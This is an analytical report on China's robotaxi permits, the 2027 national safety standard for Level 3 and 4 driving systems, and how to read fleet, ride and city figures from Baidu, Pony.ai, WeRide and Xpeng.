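The table shows the stages in order. The distances for testing and free rides come from a 2025 consultation draft of Shenzhen's implementing rules. The final rules took effect on 1 June 2026, and some figures may have changed. The distances for paid pilots come from Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, as summarised in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

| Stage | Who grants it | Main evidence | Fares? |
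|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety operator at the wheel | City transport, industry and police departments | Simulation results, 1,000 km on a closed site and an independent test report | No |
| Testing with the driver's seat empty | The same departments | 30,000 km of automated driving on the road, and a driverless test on a closed site | No |
| Demonstration with volunteer passengers | The same departments | 240 hours or 1,000 km of testing per car on the same roads; 10,000 km of driverless testing if the driver's seat will be empty | No |
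| Demonstration operation, or paid pilot | The city or district | 30,000 km of demonstrations in China or 10,000 km in Pingshan, plus 240 hours or 1,000 km per car | Yes |
| Commercial service | MIIT or the city approves the model, police register the car and the transport department licenses the business | Product approval, registration and transport licences | Yes |

Chinese rules use two terms for carrying passengers on a trial basis that are easy to confuse in translation. Xiamen Municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026) uses "demonstration application" for trial runs with people or goods and "demonstration operation" for trial runs as a business, and only the second term suggests that passengers may pay.

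Under the Shenzhen draft, passengers in a demonstration application are adult volunteers who register under their real names and sign an agreement after the company explains the risks. The company insures each of them for at least 2 million yuan. Shenzhen's regulation on intelligent and connected vehicles, as amended in 2026, forbids companies from running an unlicensed transport business during tests and demonstrations. A robotaxi ride may therefore be free because of the permit's limits rather than as a promotion.

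The distances are modest for a busy fleet. A car that drives 300 km a day reaches 30,000 km in 100 days, and ten cars would reach it in ten days if they could pool their distance. The Shenzhen draft doesn't make clear whether they can. Pingshan requires 15,000 km of local testing before a car's first run with the driver's seat empty, and it lets up to five matching cars pool that distance. Jiangmen, a smaller city in the same province, requires much more before a paid pilot: 200,000 km of testing, 100,000 km of demonstrations and at least 10,000 passengers carried.

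The draft also limits how quickly a company can expand. The company may start with no more than ten passenger cars with empty driver's seats, and can apply for more after 1,000 km without a traffic offence or a crash for which its car was mainly at fault. It must also begin on the simplest of four grades of road and pass a review before moving to each harder grade.

Full commercial service requires approval of the vehicle model itself. Under Shanghai's rules of October 2026, only models in MIIT's national catalogue qualify. Shenzhen also has its own catalogue of models that have passed inspection against the city's standards, so a robotaxi there could enter commercial service without national approval of the model. The operator would still need a transport business licence, and each car would need a transport certificate. A company that tests without permission in Shenzhen risks a fine of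 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the police can seize the car.

### Four cities

Beijing, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Wuhan all have local laws on automated vehicles. In the table, Shenzhen's provisions come from the city's regulation, and the other cities' provisions come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

| City | Local law in force | Notable provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Since April 2025, with detailed testing rules since October 2025 | Testing with a safety operator comes before driverless testing; the city can recognise tests done elsewhere |
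| Shenzhen | Since August 2022, with major changes from July 2026 | A Level 4 car may run without a driver, but only where the traffic police allow it |
| Guangzhou | Since February 2025 | Covers industry development, roadside equipment, new uses, safety and liability |
| Wuhan | Since March 2025 | Provides for roadside and cloud systems that support the cars |

The guide doesn't give distance thresholds for Beijing, Guangzhou or Wuhan, so readers can't tell from its summaries which city is strictest. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation has also drafted a standard for closed test sites, *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*. It has separate tests for minimal-risk manoeuvres, running without a driver and the car's connection to the cloud, so a car that is good at avoiding pedestrians could still fail one of them.

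Shenzhen's legislature passed changes to the city's automated-vehicle law on 25 May 2026. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) calls them the first major revision of China's earliest local law on the subject. The city may now explore opening whole districts, or all of Shenzhen, to tests, demonstrations and paid pilots. It still has to write the detailed rules, and a car without a driver must stay on roads the police have designated, so the headline slightly overstates the law.

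Most Level 4 cars in Shenzhen must also keep manual controls, even if nobody is expected to use them. The regulation lists several measures for the minimal-risk manoeuvre, including switching on the hazard lights, parking out of the way of traffic, slowing down and using remote assistance. It joins them with "or", so it doesn't clearly require every car to leave the traffic lane.

Shenzhen makes the owner or manager of a Level 4 car responsible for traffic offences while the system is driving, and for compensation when the car is at fault in a crash. For a robotaxi, the responsible party will often be the operator, which can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the harm. The draft national traffic law would instead make the manufacturer or importer responsible for the offences, so Shenzhen may have to change this part of its regulation if the draft passes.

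### One word, two permissions

In the Shenzhen draft, a "driverless" car has no driver in the driver's seat. An employee may still be aboard, since the draft requires each car to show whether a command came from the driver's seat, another seat or a remote station. The company must also assign a safety officer to every car.

Shanghai's rules require each car with no safety officer inside to have its own remote safety officer by default. The city can approve one remote officer for up to three cars, the same limit as in the transport ministry's guidelines. If a car can't continue, the company must send staff to reach it within 15 minutes.

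A headline could describe both permissions as "driverless testing", but only the Shanghai permission necessarily means that the taxi is fully driverless, with no employee aboard. A Shenzhen taxi may be fully driverless too, or it might have an employee in the front passenger seat, and the word "driverless" on the permit doesn't establish which.

A "driverless" permit also doesn't necessarily let the public ride. Momenta announced a robotaxi approval in Shenzhen in July 2026. Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) mentioned the city's support for fully driverless testing, but the approval itself was for road testing. A reader comparing two permits needs to know where any safety operator sits, whether passengers may ride and whether the company may charge them.

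### The national standard from July 2027

From 1 July 2027, a national safety standard will apply alongside city permits. GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, and it replaces the recommended standard of 2024. Regulators approved it on 30 July 2026, and MIIT announced it on 4 August. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026).

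The central requirement in MIIT's announcement is that the system be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive human driver. The system must not create unreasonable risks for its users or anyone else on the road.

To support that claim, a manufacturer must manage safety throughout the system's life, from design and production to use on the road. MIIT divides this work into safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement. The manufacturer remains responsible after approval. If a car in service keeps braking for shadows, for example, the company needs a process for finding the fault, judging the risk and correcting it.

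Inspectors check the company's processes and its safety file, which sets out the evidence that the system is safe. An independent laboratory then runs confirmation tests using three existing national standards, for simulation, closed tracks and public roads. The company must also run its own tests of all three kinds during development.

Manufacturers must tell users the automation level, what the system can and can't do, how it behaves and when a person's role changes. They can use websites and in-car screens as well as the manual. As in the national pilot, a Level 3 car must also monitor whether the driver can take over.

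The rule on lost communications matters most for robotaxis. TechNode reported that the final text covers remote assistance. According to 凤凰网, the June draft required the car to carry out a reasonable control strategy using its own systems if the connection was unstable or remote assistance failed.

That requirement leaves open whether a car may simply stop where it is, since it can do that by itself too. 凤凰网 links the rule to the Wuhan stoppage of March 2026, when robotaxis lost contact with the cloud and stopped in the road. If inspectors accept a stop in a live lane as reasonable, a car could pass even if a whole fleet doing the same would block a ring road. A stronger test would cut the connection to many cars at once and count how many reached a place out of traffic.

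The draft standard was open for outside comment only from 17 to 24 June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026). The draft traffic law may add another test, since it would require each automated model to show that it obeys traffic rules before approval.

In June 2026 the United Nations approved a global technical regulation on automated driving, whose development China had helped to lead. MIIT says its standard agrees with the regulation's core requirements and adds more detail on each automation level, user training and test scenarios. A Chinese exporter should therefore be able to reuse much of its safety evidence abroad, although it will still need local approval for the car and permission to run a taxi service. Some of that evidence may need updating, because China and six other members of the UN's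 vehicle-rules forum have proposed work on amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### What approval and a permit prove

Product approval is evidence about a vehicle model and its manufacturer. From July 2027, it will show that inspectors accepted the manufacturer's safety processes and file, and that the system passed the confirmation tests. It won't show whether a particular operator answers calls from stuck cars or keeps the sensors clean.

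A local permit is evidence about an operator, a set of cars and certain roads. It shows that the operator has insurance, trained staff, a way to monitor the cars and some driving experience in the area. But the inspectors may have tested only a few of the cars. Under the Shenzhen draft, an applicant needs to submit only 2 percent of a first batch of matching cars for testing, with a minimum of one, so one car could represent a batch of 50.

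Neither document gives a crash rate, and the required distances are too short to show that the rate is low. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Baidu's road tests, 30,000 km without a crash gives 95 percent confidence only that crashes happen less than once in 10,000 km. Many people drive 10,000 km in a year, and someone who crashed every year would be a bad driver. The Shenzhen condition is weaker still, because it counts only crashes for which the automated car is mainly or fully responsible.

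Suppose, for illustration, that an attentive driver caused an injury once every million km. Robotaxis would have to drive 3 million km without causing an injury to show, with the same confidence, that they did no worse. A hundred taxis each driving 300 km a day could cover that distance in 100 days, but a laboratory running confirmation tests couldn't. The comparison with an attentive driver will therefore depend heavily on the safety file and simulation until the cars have a long service record.

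Authorities collect information that could fill this gap. Shanghai requires a report within 24 hours of a crash that sets off an airbag or injures someone, and an analysis within five days. Pingshan normally allows 12 hours for a first report, but only one hour after the most serious crashes. These reports go to officials. Shenzhen's regulation requires the city to publish where and when the cars run, but not how often they crash.

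MIIT is also drafting a mandatory standard for reporting safety events to a national platform. The project began in September 2026 on an 18-month schedule, so the standard should be ready in about March 2028. It could give regulators comparable figures for the whole country, but the public would benefit only if someone published them.

### Twenty thousand test licences

On 27 July 2026, Guo Shougang of MIIT gave totals of more than 20,000 test licences, 57,000 km of open roads and 220 million km of testing. *Plus de 20 000 licences d'essai pour véhicules intelligents et connectés* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gave all three figures for "this year", which would mean the first 208 days of 2026.

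Guo's figures are probably running totals rather than annual ones, although the report doesn't settle the matter. The testing distance could be an annual total, since it works out at an easily driven 53 km a day for each of 20,000 licensed vehicles. The other two figures are harder to believe as annual totals, because cities would have had to issue 96 licences and open 274 km of road every day in a year that also brought a halt to new permits. The drafting note for Shenzhen's rules also gives national totals for driverless roads and permits, and it describes the road total as cumulative.

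If they are, the average is about 11,000 km per licence over the whole life of the programme. Distances vary widely, since some robotaxis drive that far in a few weeks while other test vehicles may hardly move. The 220 million km includes supervised testing, so it isn't a total for driverless cars. According to Shenzhen's drafting note, there were just over 710 permits nationwide in 2024 for cars with nobody inside, and about 9,800 km of roads where they could run.

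## What the fleets of Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide do

Permits show what a robotaxi company may do, but most figures on what it actually does come from the company itself. Pony.ai counted 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, and WeRide counted more than 2,300 a month later. Baidu's robotaxis drove about 34 million km between July and September. None of these figures shows how many taxis carry paying passengers on an ordinary day with no employee aboard, which is what most readers would want to know.

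### From the factory to an empty driver's seat

A robotaxi can become part of a company's fleet long before anyone rides in it. The table follows 1,000 imaginary cars.

| Count | Cars | Where the others are |
|---|---|---|
| Built | 1,000 | |
| Licensed for public roads | 800 | 200 are waiting for number plates |
| Carrying passengers on a typical day | 600 | 200 are testing or under repair |
| Carrying passengers fully driverless | 400 | 200 still have a safety operator |

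An operator could truthfully announce a fleet of 1,000, while a more cautious company with the same cars might announce 400. If a press release gives only a "fleet" size, it is safer to assume that the number includes cars that aren't carrying passengers.

Pony.ai and WeRide both have partners that buy robotaxis and put them into service, so a car can bring in revenue before it has carried a passenger. Pony.ai's product revenue grew by 124.5 percent in the first nine months of 2026, about twice as fast as its service revenue, and 虎嗅网 attributes this mainly to deliveries of complete robotaxis to partners. These deliveries don't show whether passengers will want the rides.

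City counts have the same problem. A company may announce a city, map its streets, test there with safety operators, carry invited guests and finally open a paid service, and it can add the city to its total at any of these stages. The words "footprint" and "presence" are warning signs because they can refer to any stage.

Baidu doubled its fleet in Dubai in the third quarter of 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). A growth rate like this is of little use without a starting number, because the fleet could have grown from 50 cars to 100 or from 500 to 1,000.

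### Baidu's cities, rides and kilometres

Apollo Go was active in 30 cities by October 2026, 杨 reported, two more than at the time of the second-quarter results, but its activities vary widely between cities. In Shenzhen, it carries passengers in fully driverless cars, and orders for these rides rose by about 170 percent in three months. In London it is testing on public roads, and in Hong Kong it is running driverless tests on the airport island. The number of cities where anyone can hail an Apollo Go taxi with nobody inside is therefore probably well below 30.

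Baidu's distance figures are more informative. Baidu (2026) reported in its second-quarter release that its cars had driven more than 350 million km autonomously, including more than 240 million km fully driverless. About 69 percent of the distance was therefore driverless, and the remaining 110 million km or so had a safety operator aboard. By 31 October the total had passed 390 million km. If the driverless share stayed the same, about 270 million km of that was driverless.

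It is better to use the quarterly distance than to subtract one of these totals from another, which can mislead. The difference between 350 million and 390 million km is 40 million km, more than the 34 million km that Baidu reported for the whole third quarter. The figures don't conflict, because the periods are different and "over 350 million" might mean 358 million.

That distance also gives a rough idea of how many cars were in use. Over 92 days, 34 million km is about 370,000 km a day. If each car drove 300 km a day, the distance assumed earlier for a busy robotaxi, that would take about 1,230 cars. At 200 km a day, it would take about 1,850. Baidu may own many more cars, since these estimates leave out any that were parked.

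The ride totals show a slowdown that does not appear in the distance totals. The three figures in the table come from China Daily, Baidu's results for the fourth quarter of 2025 and Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

| Date | Rides since the service began | Added in about six months |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Over 14 million | |
| February 2026 | Over 20 million | About 6 million |
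| August 2026 | Over 23 million | About 3 million |

The drop is too large to be a result of rounding. If Baidu rounded each total down to the nearest million, it added between 5 and 7 million rides in the first six months and between 2 and 4 million in the next six. Baidu's suspension in Wuhan after the March 2026 stoppage falls in the slower period and probably accounts for much of the difference.

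Before that, the service had been growing quickly. It provided 2.2 million fully driverless rides in the second quarter of 2025 and 3.4 million in the fourth. Baidu also reported a peak of more than 300,000 rides in a week during the fourth quarter, when the weekly average was about 259,000. The average is a better measure of the business than the peak, which shows what the fleet can handle. On these figures, Apollo Go provided roughly as many rides in about six months of 2026 as in the last three months of 2025.

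Dividing the total distance by the total number of rides gives about 15 km per ride. The average passenger trip must have been shorter, because the total distance also includes testing and the drive to each pick-up point.

### Pony.ai's 2,768 cars

Pony.ai's best-known figure is the size of its fleet, 2,768 cars. This total doesn't separate cars carrying passengers from those in testing, or driverless cars from supervised ones. Pony.ai's third-quarter results state that all three of its seventh-generation models are now in fully driverless commercial service, so some cars of each model run without a safety operator, though not necessarily all.

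Pony.ai's revenue from passenger fares rose by nearly 400 percent in a year, which is indirect evidence that the cars are busier. Longer trips or higher prices could explain part of the increase, but the company couldn't have produced that kind of growth by adding cars that sat unused.

Pony.ai's service has changed most in Guangzhou. The company used to run separate service areas in the city centre and in Nansha, a district far to the south. In April 2026 it received a demonstration operation permit, which allows it to charge fares, and it has since joined the two areas into one of more than 1,000 square km. Passengers can now book a trip from Nansha to the centre. 杨 notes that these trips bring in higher fares and keep the cars in use for longer, and that crossing districts and rivers tests the software on more kinds of road.

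Pony.ai compares its service area in Guangzhou to nearly nine San Franciscos, but passengers can learn little from its size about how long they will have to wait. Even if Pony.ai had sent its entire fleet to Guangzhou, it would have had fewer than three cars per square km there, and it also has to supply Shenzhen, Shanghai and its partners abroad. Passengers could judge the service much better from the average wait and the share of requests that end in a ride.

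Pony.ai says it is the only company with a fully driverless commercial service at Shenzhen Bao'an International Airport, and that no airport in China's other first-tier cities has one. Airports are difficult for robotaxis because cars stop briefly in crowded lanes, people step out between them with luggage, and staff may direct traffic by hand. The service is a real achievement if it runs at busy hours and stops close to the terminal, but less impressive if passengers have to walk to a quiet car park. The results don't show which is the case.

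Elsewhere the service is less developed. In Shanghai, Pony.ai has added newly permitted driverless cars to its demonstration operation in Pudong and expects to extend the service to Zhangjiang, Beicai and Kangqiao, which are also in the district. It has also begun what it calls "deployment" in Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin, a part of Zhuhai next to Macau. 杨 describes this work as deployment and testing, which is not enough to count them as places with a robotaxi service yet.

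### WeRide's 4,100 vehicles

WeRide reported about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles worldwide on 31 October 2026. Just over 2,300 of them, or 56 percent, were robotaxis. WeRide also makes driverless minibuses and street sweepers, which face different conditions. A sweeper, for example, can drive slowly and carries no passengers. Pony.ai has more robotaxis than WeRide, so comparing WeRide's 4,100 vehicles with Pony.ai's 2,768 would give a misleading picture of their robotaxi fleets.

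WeRide had more than 1,800 robotaxis at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网, which fits the company's own figure of 26 percent growth in three months. Over the same period, its Middle East fleet grew from about 400 to about 600, accounting for roughly two of every five cars added.

More than 90 percent of WeRide's robotaxi revenue came from abroad in the third quarter, although only about a quarter of its robotaxis were in the Middle East. Outside China, local partners pay for the cars and do most of the daily work, while WeRide supplies the driving technology and remote support. Robotaxi revenue includes partners' fees as well as passengers' fares, so the share of revenue from abroad isn't the share of rides taken there.

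WeRide reported that its robotaxis in China each completed an average of 21 orders a day in the third quarter, and that one car completed a record 33. Its total robotaxi revenue that quarter was slightly over 100 million yuan, so at most about 10 million yuan came from China. WeRide had about 1,400 robotaxis outside the Middle East at the end of July. If all of them had completed 21 orders a day, they would have provided about 2.7 million rides in the quarter, and WeRide would have earned less than 4 yuan (about 60 US cents) per ride.

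Four yuan is very little for a taxi ride. The most likely explanation is that the average of 21 rides a day covers only cars in regular service, and that many others were testing or waiting to start. At an assumed 20 yuan a ride, about 260 cars doing 21 rides a day would bring in 10 million yuan in a quarter. By this rough estimate, the number of taxis at work may be far below the fleet total. Other explanations are possible. WeRide may have offered large discounts, or its partners may have kept most of the fares, and some of the 1,400 cars were in Europe or Singapore.

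WeRide's Chinese service is strongest in Guangzhou, where it covers the core of Huangpu district and all of Tianhe and Haizhu. 凤凰网 reports the average of 21 orders for Guangzhou alone, whereas WeRide reports it for the whole country. WeRide also said that its registered users rose by 143.5 percent in three months, but some of them may never have taken a ride.

WeRide's automated driving business covers 13 countries and more than 60 cities, according to 新快报, but this includes all of its products. The company reports having licences in nine countries, so it does business in at least four without one. In Slovakia, for example, its minibuses have only just arrived and begun testing. The country total therefore doesn't show where WeRide runs taxis, which has to be checked city by city.

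### What is running abroad

All three companies now operate outside mainland China and work with the American ride-hailing company Uber, so passengers can't tell from an Uber booking whose software will drive the car. The table shows the situation in autumn 2026.

| Place | Company | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide | Paid, fully driverless service |
| Dubai | Baidu | Paid, fully driverless service |
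| Dubai | WeRide | Public service; unclear how many cars are driverless |
| Zagreb | Pony.ai | Public service since April; driverless trial with invited riders since September |
| Zurich area | WeRide | Robotaxi service, but unclear whether it is driverless; driverless minibus at the airport |
| Switzerland | Baidu | Road tests with the bus company PostBus |
| Manchester | Pony.ai | Road tests |
| London | Baidu | Road tests with Uber and Lyft |
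| London | Pony.ai | Plan |
| Madrid | WeRide | Mapping, with a licence to test |

#### Abu Dhabi and Dubai

The Gulf is the only foreign region where Chinese companies clearly run paid taxis with no staff in the car. WeRide and Uber began fully driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. WeRide's cars now serve the main parts of the central districts in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Baidu expanded its driverless commercial service area in Dubai in the third quarter.

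WeRide calls itself Uber's largest self-driving partner outside the United States by number of fully driverless robotaxis on Uber's platform, but doesn't give that number. The figure of 600 cars covers its whole Middle East fleet, so it isn't a count of driverless cars or of cars available through Uber.

#### Zagreb

Pony.ai offers two kinds of ride in Zagreb, Croatia, which news reports sometimes confuse. The public has been able to book its cars since 8 April 2026, through Uber or a local app called Verne. In September the company started carrying passengers without a safety operator aboard, but only by invitation. The public service presumably still uses safety operators, since the invitation-only trial would be unnecessary if that service were already fully driverless.

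The operation is small. Its cars drove just over 200,000 km between the launch and the end of October, or about 970 km a day, which three or four busy robotaxis could cover. The cars completed several thousand rides and drove at least 20 km for each one, so a good part of the distance was probably testing or running empty.

Zagreb still matters because a European regulator has allowed a car with nobody at the wheel to carry passengers there, and Pony.ai can learn how well its software handles trams, local road markings and Croatian drivers. But the results can't yet show that the service would work with hundreds of cars, or that strangers would choose it over an ordinary taxi at the same price.

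#### Zurich and Madrid

WeRide's minibus at Zurich Airport now runs fully driverless, with no safety operator inside. WeRide also has a robotaxi project with Swiss Federal Railways, and 凤凰网 lists the canton of Zurich among the places where the company offers robotaxi rides. A claim that WeRide is "driverless in Zurich" may therefore be about the bus or the taxi.

In September 2026 WeRide, Uber and AVOMO received what WeRide called Spain's first national operating licence for Level 4 passenger cars. The licence allows WeRide's GXR robotaxi to test in Spain. WeRide has begun mapping the Madrid area before launching a service there, which it describes as its first joint launch with these partners in Europe. Despite the licence's name, this would be the start of road testing on the scale used for Chinese permits, well before the stages at which companies carry passengers or charge fares.

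#### London and the plans beyond it

None of the three companies was reported to be carrying paying passengers in London in autumn 2026. Baidu is the furthest along, and is gradually expanding the area where it tests with Uber and Lyft. Pony.ai has plans for London, but its British road tests are in Manchester. An article about "Chinese robotaxis in London" could therefore cover both companies, even though only Baidu has cars on the road there.

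Pony.ai's largest figure for deployment abroad is also its least certain. It plans to deploy more than 2,000 robotaxis with Uber in five European cities, and more than 4,000 when other partners are included, which is well above its present worldwide fleet. According to 杨, Uber and the other partners have "committed" to deploying these cars, but in its stock exchange filing Pony.ai says only that it is negotiating agreements. The filing is more reliable because companies have legal reasons to word such documents carefully, so the 4,000 cars are only a statement of interest until the partners sign contracts.

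Kazakhstan is at an even earlier stage. Baidu has signed a memorandum of understanding there with Turlov Private Holding, and Pony.ai has signed one with Nvidia and the ride-hailing company inDrive. Both are agreements to explore the idea, though a map of either company's "global presence" might still include Kazakhstan.

### Targets and deliveries

Of the three companies, Baidu has most clearly missed a target. In November 2021 its chief executive, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go would reach 65 cities by 2025 and 100 by 2030. By October 2026 its footprint was 30 cities, less than half the 2025 target, and that count included cities without a driverless service. To reach 100 by the end of 2030, Baidu would have to add about 17 cities a year.

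The confident forecast of 65 cities was far off, but technology is not the only reason. A company needs permission to enter a city, and it may do better with 500 cars in one city than with ten in each of 50. Apollo Go provided millions of rides without coming near 65 cities, which suggests that the number of cities was a poor target.

Pony.ai's record on fleet size is much better. In late 2025 it aimed to have more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026, and it later raised the target to 3,500. It had 2,768 at the end of September, so it needed 732 more in three months, or about eight a day. That looks possible for a car built on an ordinary production line. But the cars also need number plates, permits and somewhere to operate, so Pony.ai could reach 3,500 without having all of them in service.

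Pony.ai's other target for the year, deployment in 20 cities, will be harder to judge. If "deployment" includes places like Hangzhou, where the company is still in initial deployment and testing, it could meet the target with far fewer than 20 cities open to passengers. Its latest results don't show whether it met its earlier target for remote assistants. Companies tend to repeat the targets they are meeting, so a list of the ones they stop mentioning is useful.

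WeRide intends to cover all of central Abu Dhabi and Dubai by the end of 2026. In November it was covering the main parts. Whether it succeeds will depend partly on where it draws the boundary of the centre. A published map of the service area would make the claim easier to check than a press release would.

The table compares the companies' latest figures. Pony.ai's distances come from its November 2024 prospectus and are badly out of date. A blank cell means no comparable figure was available.

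| Company | Robotaxis | Robotaxis running fully driverless | Cities | Rides | Total autonomous distance | Fully driverless distance | Main foreign service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | | | 30 in its "footprint", October 2026 | Over 23 million, August 2026 | Over 390 million km, October 2026 | Over 240 million km, second-quarter 2026 results | Dubai, paid and driverless |
| Pony.ai | 2,768, September 2026 | | | | 33.5 million km, 2024 | 3.9 million km, 2024 | Zagreb, driverless for invited riders only |
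| WeRide | Over 2,300, October 2026 | | Over 60 for all its products, November 2026 | | | | Abu Dhabi, paid and driverless |

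## Robotaxis from carmakers and their suppliers

A robotaxi's driving software may come from a different company than the carmaker whose badge it carries. Pony.ai developed its seventh-generation taxis with Toyota, BAIC and GAC, but the taxis use Pony.ai's own driving system. The company's price for its 2027 taxi covers a base vehicle and a driving kit, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026). A carmaker that provides only the base vehicle is a vehicle supplier, and it could sell thousands of robotaxis without knowing how to make a car drive itself.

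Xpeng builds the car and also develops the driving system. Momenta develops the system but has no car factory.

| Robotaxi | Who builds the car? | Who develops the driving system? | Who runs the taxis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, seventh generation | Partner carmakers | Pony.ai | Pony.ai and its partners |
| Xpeng | Xpeng | Xpeng | Xpeng during the Guangzhou trial, partners later |
| Momenta | Partner carmakers | Momenta | Ride-hailing partners, once it has permission |

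The division of work affects how easily a company can make a car driverless. Xpeng can change the software, the computer and the brakes together, whereas Momenta has to persuade a carmaker to fit backup brakes. Xpeng also sells driver assistance to the public under its own name, so Xpeng is the clearest Chinese test of whether a company can move from Level 2 driver assistance to Level 4.

### From announcement to permit

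On 5 November 2025, Xpeng said it would launch three production robotaxi models in 2026 and begin pilot operations that year (Ian, 2025, *Xpeng plans 2026 rollout of three L4 robotaxis using pure-vision ADAS*). Its chairman, He Xiaopeng, said the company wanted a service it could expand rather than a limited demonstration.

The later dates in the table come from Xpeng's own announcements, either directly from XPENG (2026) or through two Chinese news reports, 新浪汽车's *小鹏Robotaxi正式公布品牌名“小鹏悠游”* (2026) and IT之家's *小鹏Robotaxi开启主驾无人载客体验，已获批L4级示范运营资质* (2026).

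| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Permit for Level 4 road tests in Guangzhou |
| May | First production car |
| July | Employees can book a car, ride in it and reach their destination |
| August | Permit for road tests with no safety operator in the driver's seat |
| 8 October | Booking app opens to people with an invitation code |
| 26 October | Xpeng announces a demonstration permit for the whole of Guangzhou |
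| 25 November | Xpeng announces passenger rides with the driver's seat empty |

Xpeng called the May car the first robotaxi mass-produced by a Chinese carmaker using entirely in-house technology. Pony.ai's taxis also come off production lines, so the claim depends on the words "carmaker" and "in-house". "Mass-produced" describes how Xpeng makes the car, not how many it has made.

The October permit is a real step forward, but reports have overstated it. It covers all of Guangzhou, while most companies have permits for only part of a city, according to 郑 (2026) in *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质*. But when the booking app opened, it worked only in a designated area of Guangzhou, according to 快科技's *没有司机的出租车登场！小鹏Robotaxi定名“悠游”打车小程序已上线* (2026).

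China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report, calls this stage the last major test before approval for commercial operations. It may be the last major road trial, but the companies would still need the vehicle approval and licensing described earlier.

### Who is in the car, and what they pay

IT之家 quotes Xpeng's announcement that passengers are riding with nobody in the driver's seat. An employee could still be riding in another seat, and probably is, since He Xiaopeng's target for carrying passengers without a safety operator is 2027, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi completes over 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou* (2026).

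The August permit makes this less certain. 新浪汽车 described it as permission to test without a safety operator in the driver's seat, but 第一财经's *小鹏Robotaxi开启无人测试* (2026) called the same tests fully driverless. The permit's official name refers to remote testing, so Guangzhou may accept a supervisor outside the car for test runs. Until Xpeng says where its employees sit when a passenger is aboard, there isn't enough evidence to count its rides as fully driverless.

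Xpeng has not given a usable fleet size either. Its material on the October permit omitted the number of cars and the fares, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏Robotaxi获广州L4示范运营资格 初期凭邀请码开放体验* (2026). The ride count suggests that the operation is small. Xpeng had completed just over 2,200 test rides by 8 October, 快科技 reported. If they all took place after the beginning of July, that is about 22 a day, or roughly what WeRide says one of its taxis in China completes. Xpeng may have many more cars than one, since test cars can wait for hours between bookings.

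The total also shows little about growth. Xpeng reported more than 2,000 rides in August and gave the same figure in mid-November, according to 黄 (2026), in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布*. Baidu's Apollo Go provided an average of 2,200 rides about every hour and a half in late 2025.

Passengers still needed an invitation code after the permit was granted. At a company anniversary event on 5 December, He promised to open the service to the public that month. IT之家 reported that Xpeng also planned to begin demonstration operation in some areas by the end of the year with the driver's seat empty. Under both plans, an employee could still ride in every car, even if no one sat in the driver's seat.

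The permit allows Xpeng to charge fares, according to China Economic Review. During the earlier trials, the company charged 1 yuan (about 15 US cents) a ride to test the payment system, 新浪汽车 reported. Charging so little showed that the app can take payment, but not whether anyone would pay a normal taxi fare.

### What the taxi shares with a private car

Xpeng builds the taxi on the GX, its flagship SUV, which it also sells to private buyers. According to 黄, it delivered more than 20,000 GXs between July and September 2026. At that rate, Xpeng takes about 13 days to deliver as many cars as Pony.ai has in its robotaxi fleet. This supports the argument for the gradual route, since Xpeng won't need to find a factory if its taxis work.

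The taxi's computer is also a larger version of the one in Xpeng's family cars. It has four of the company's Turing chips and 3,000 TOPS of computing power, compared with the roughly 2,200 TOPS Xpeng advertised for the G7 Ultra. The driving model is the same second-generation VLA that Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, tested in China as a Level 2 system.

Like the model in private cars, the taxi's version drives without high-definition maps. It uses cameras and no lidar. XPENG says the system responds in under 80 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 1.3 metres. The figure is useful for comparing computers, but it excludes any time before a hazard becomes visible to the cameras.

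Xpeng has had to add backup systems that a supervised car can do without. 快科技 reports sixfold redundancy covering steering, braking, power and other key systems, with a switch to the backup within 100 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, the car would travel up to 1.7 metres during the switch. That is a good result if it holds for every serious failure, but outsiders would need to see the tests to know whether it does.

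It would also help to know whether privately owned GXs have the same backups. If they do, Xpeng has partly answered the objection that carmakers have no reason to pay for equipment that duplicates the driver's role. But an expensive SUV can absorb that cost far more easily than a 70,000-yuan hatchback.

Backup steering can't help a car that doesn't detect an obstacle, and the taxi has no lidar to check its cameras against. 爱范儿's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲* (2026) treats the missing sensors as an advantage, arguing that if an ordinary production car can reach Level 4, it will directly threaten companies that rely on expensive hardware. That argument depends mostly on whether such a car can reach Level 4. The hardware is also getting cheaper, as Pony.ai's expected price for its 2027 taxi shows.

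Xpeng's other major addition is a platform for remote staff, which He said in August was complete. Gasgoo calls it a platform for "intervention", while IT之家 uses the Chinese word for taking over control. The difference matters because the taxi would be Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it depended on remote takeover.

Carmakers also have to learn how to run a taxi service. 东方财富网's *小鹏Robotaxi获批广州全域L4级示范运营资格* (2026) lists what Xpeng hopes to learn in Guangzhou, including how to dispatch cars, choose pick-up points, handle abnormal situations and measure the cost of the service. A company learns very little of this from selling family cars, which was James Peng's point about carmakers starting almost from zero.

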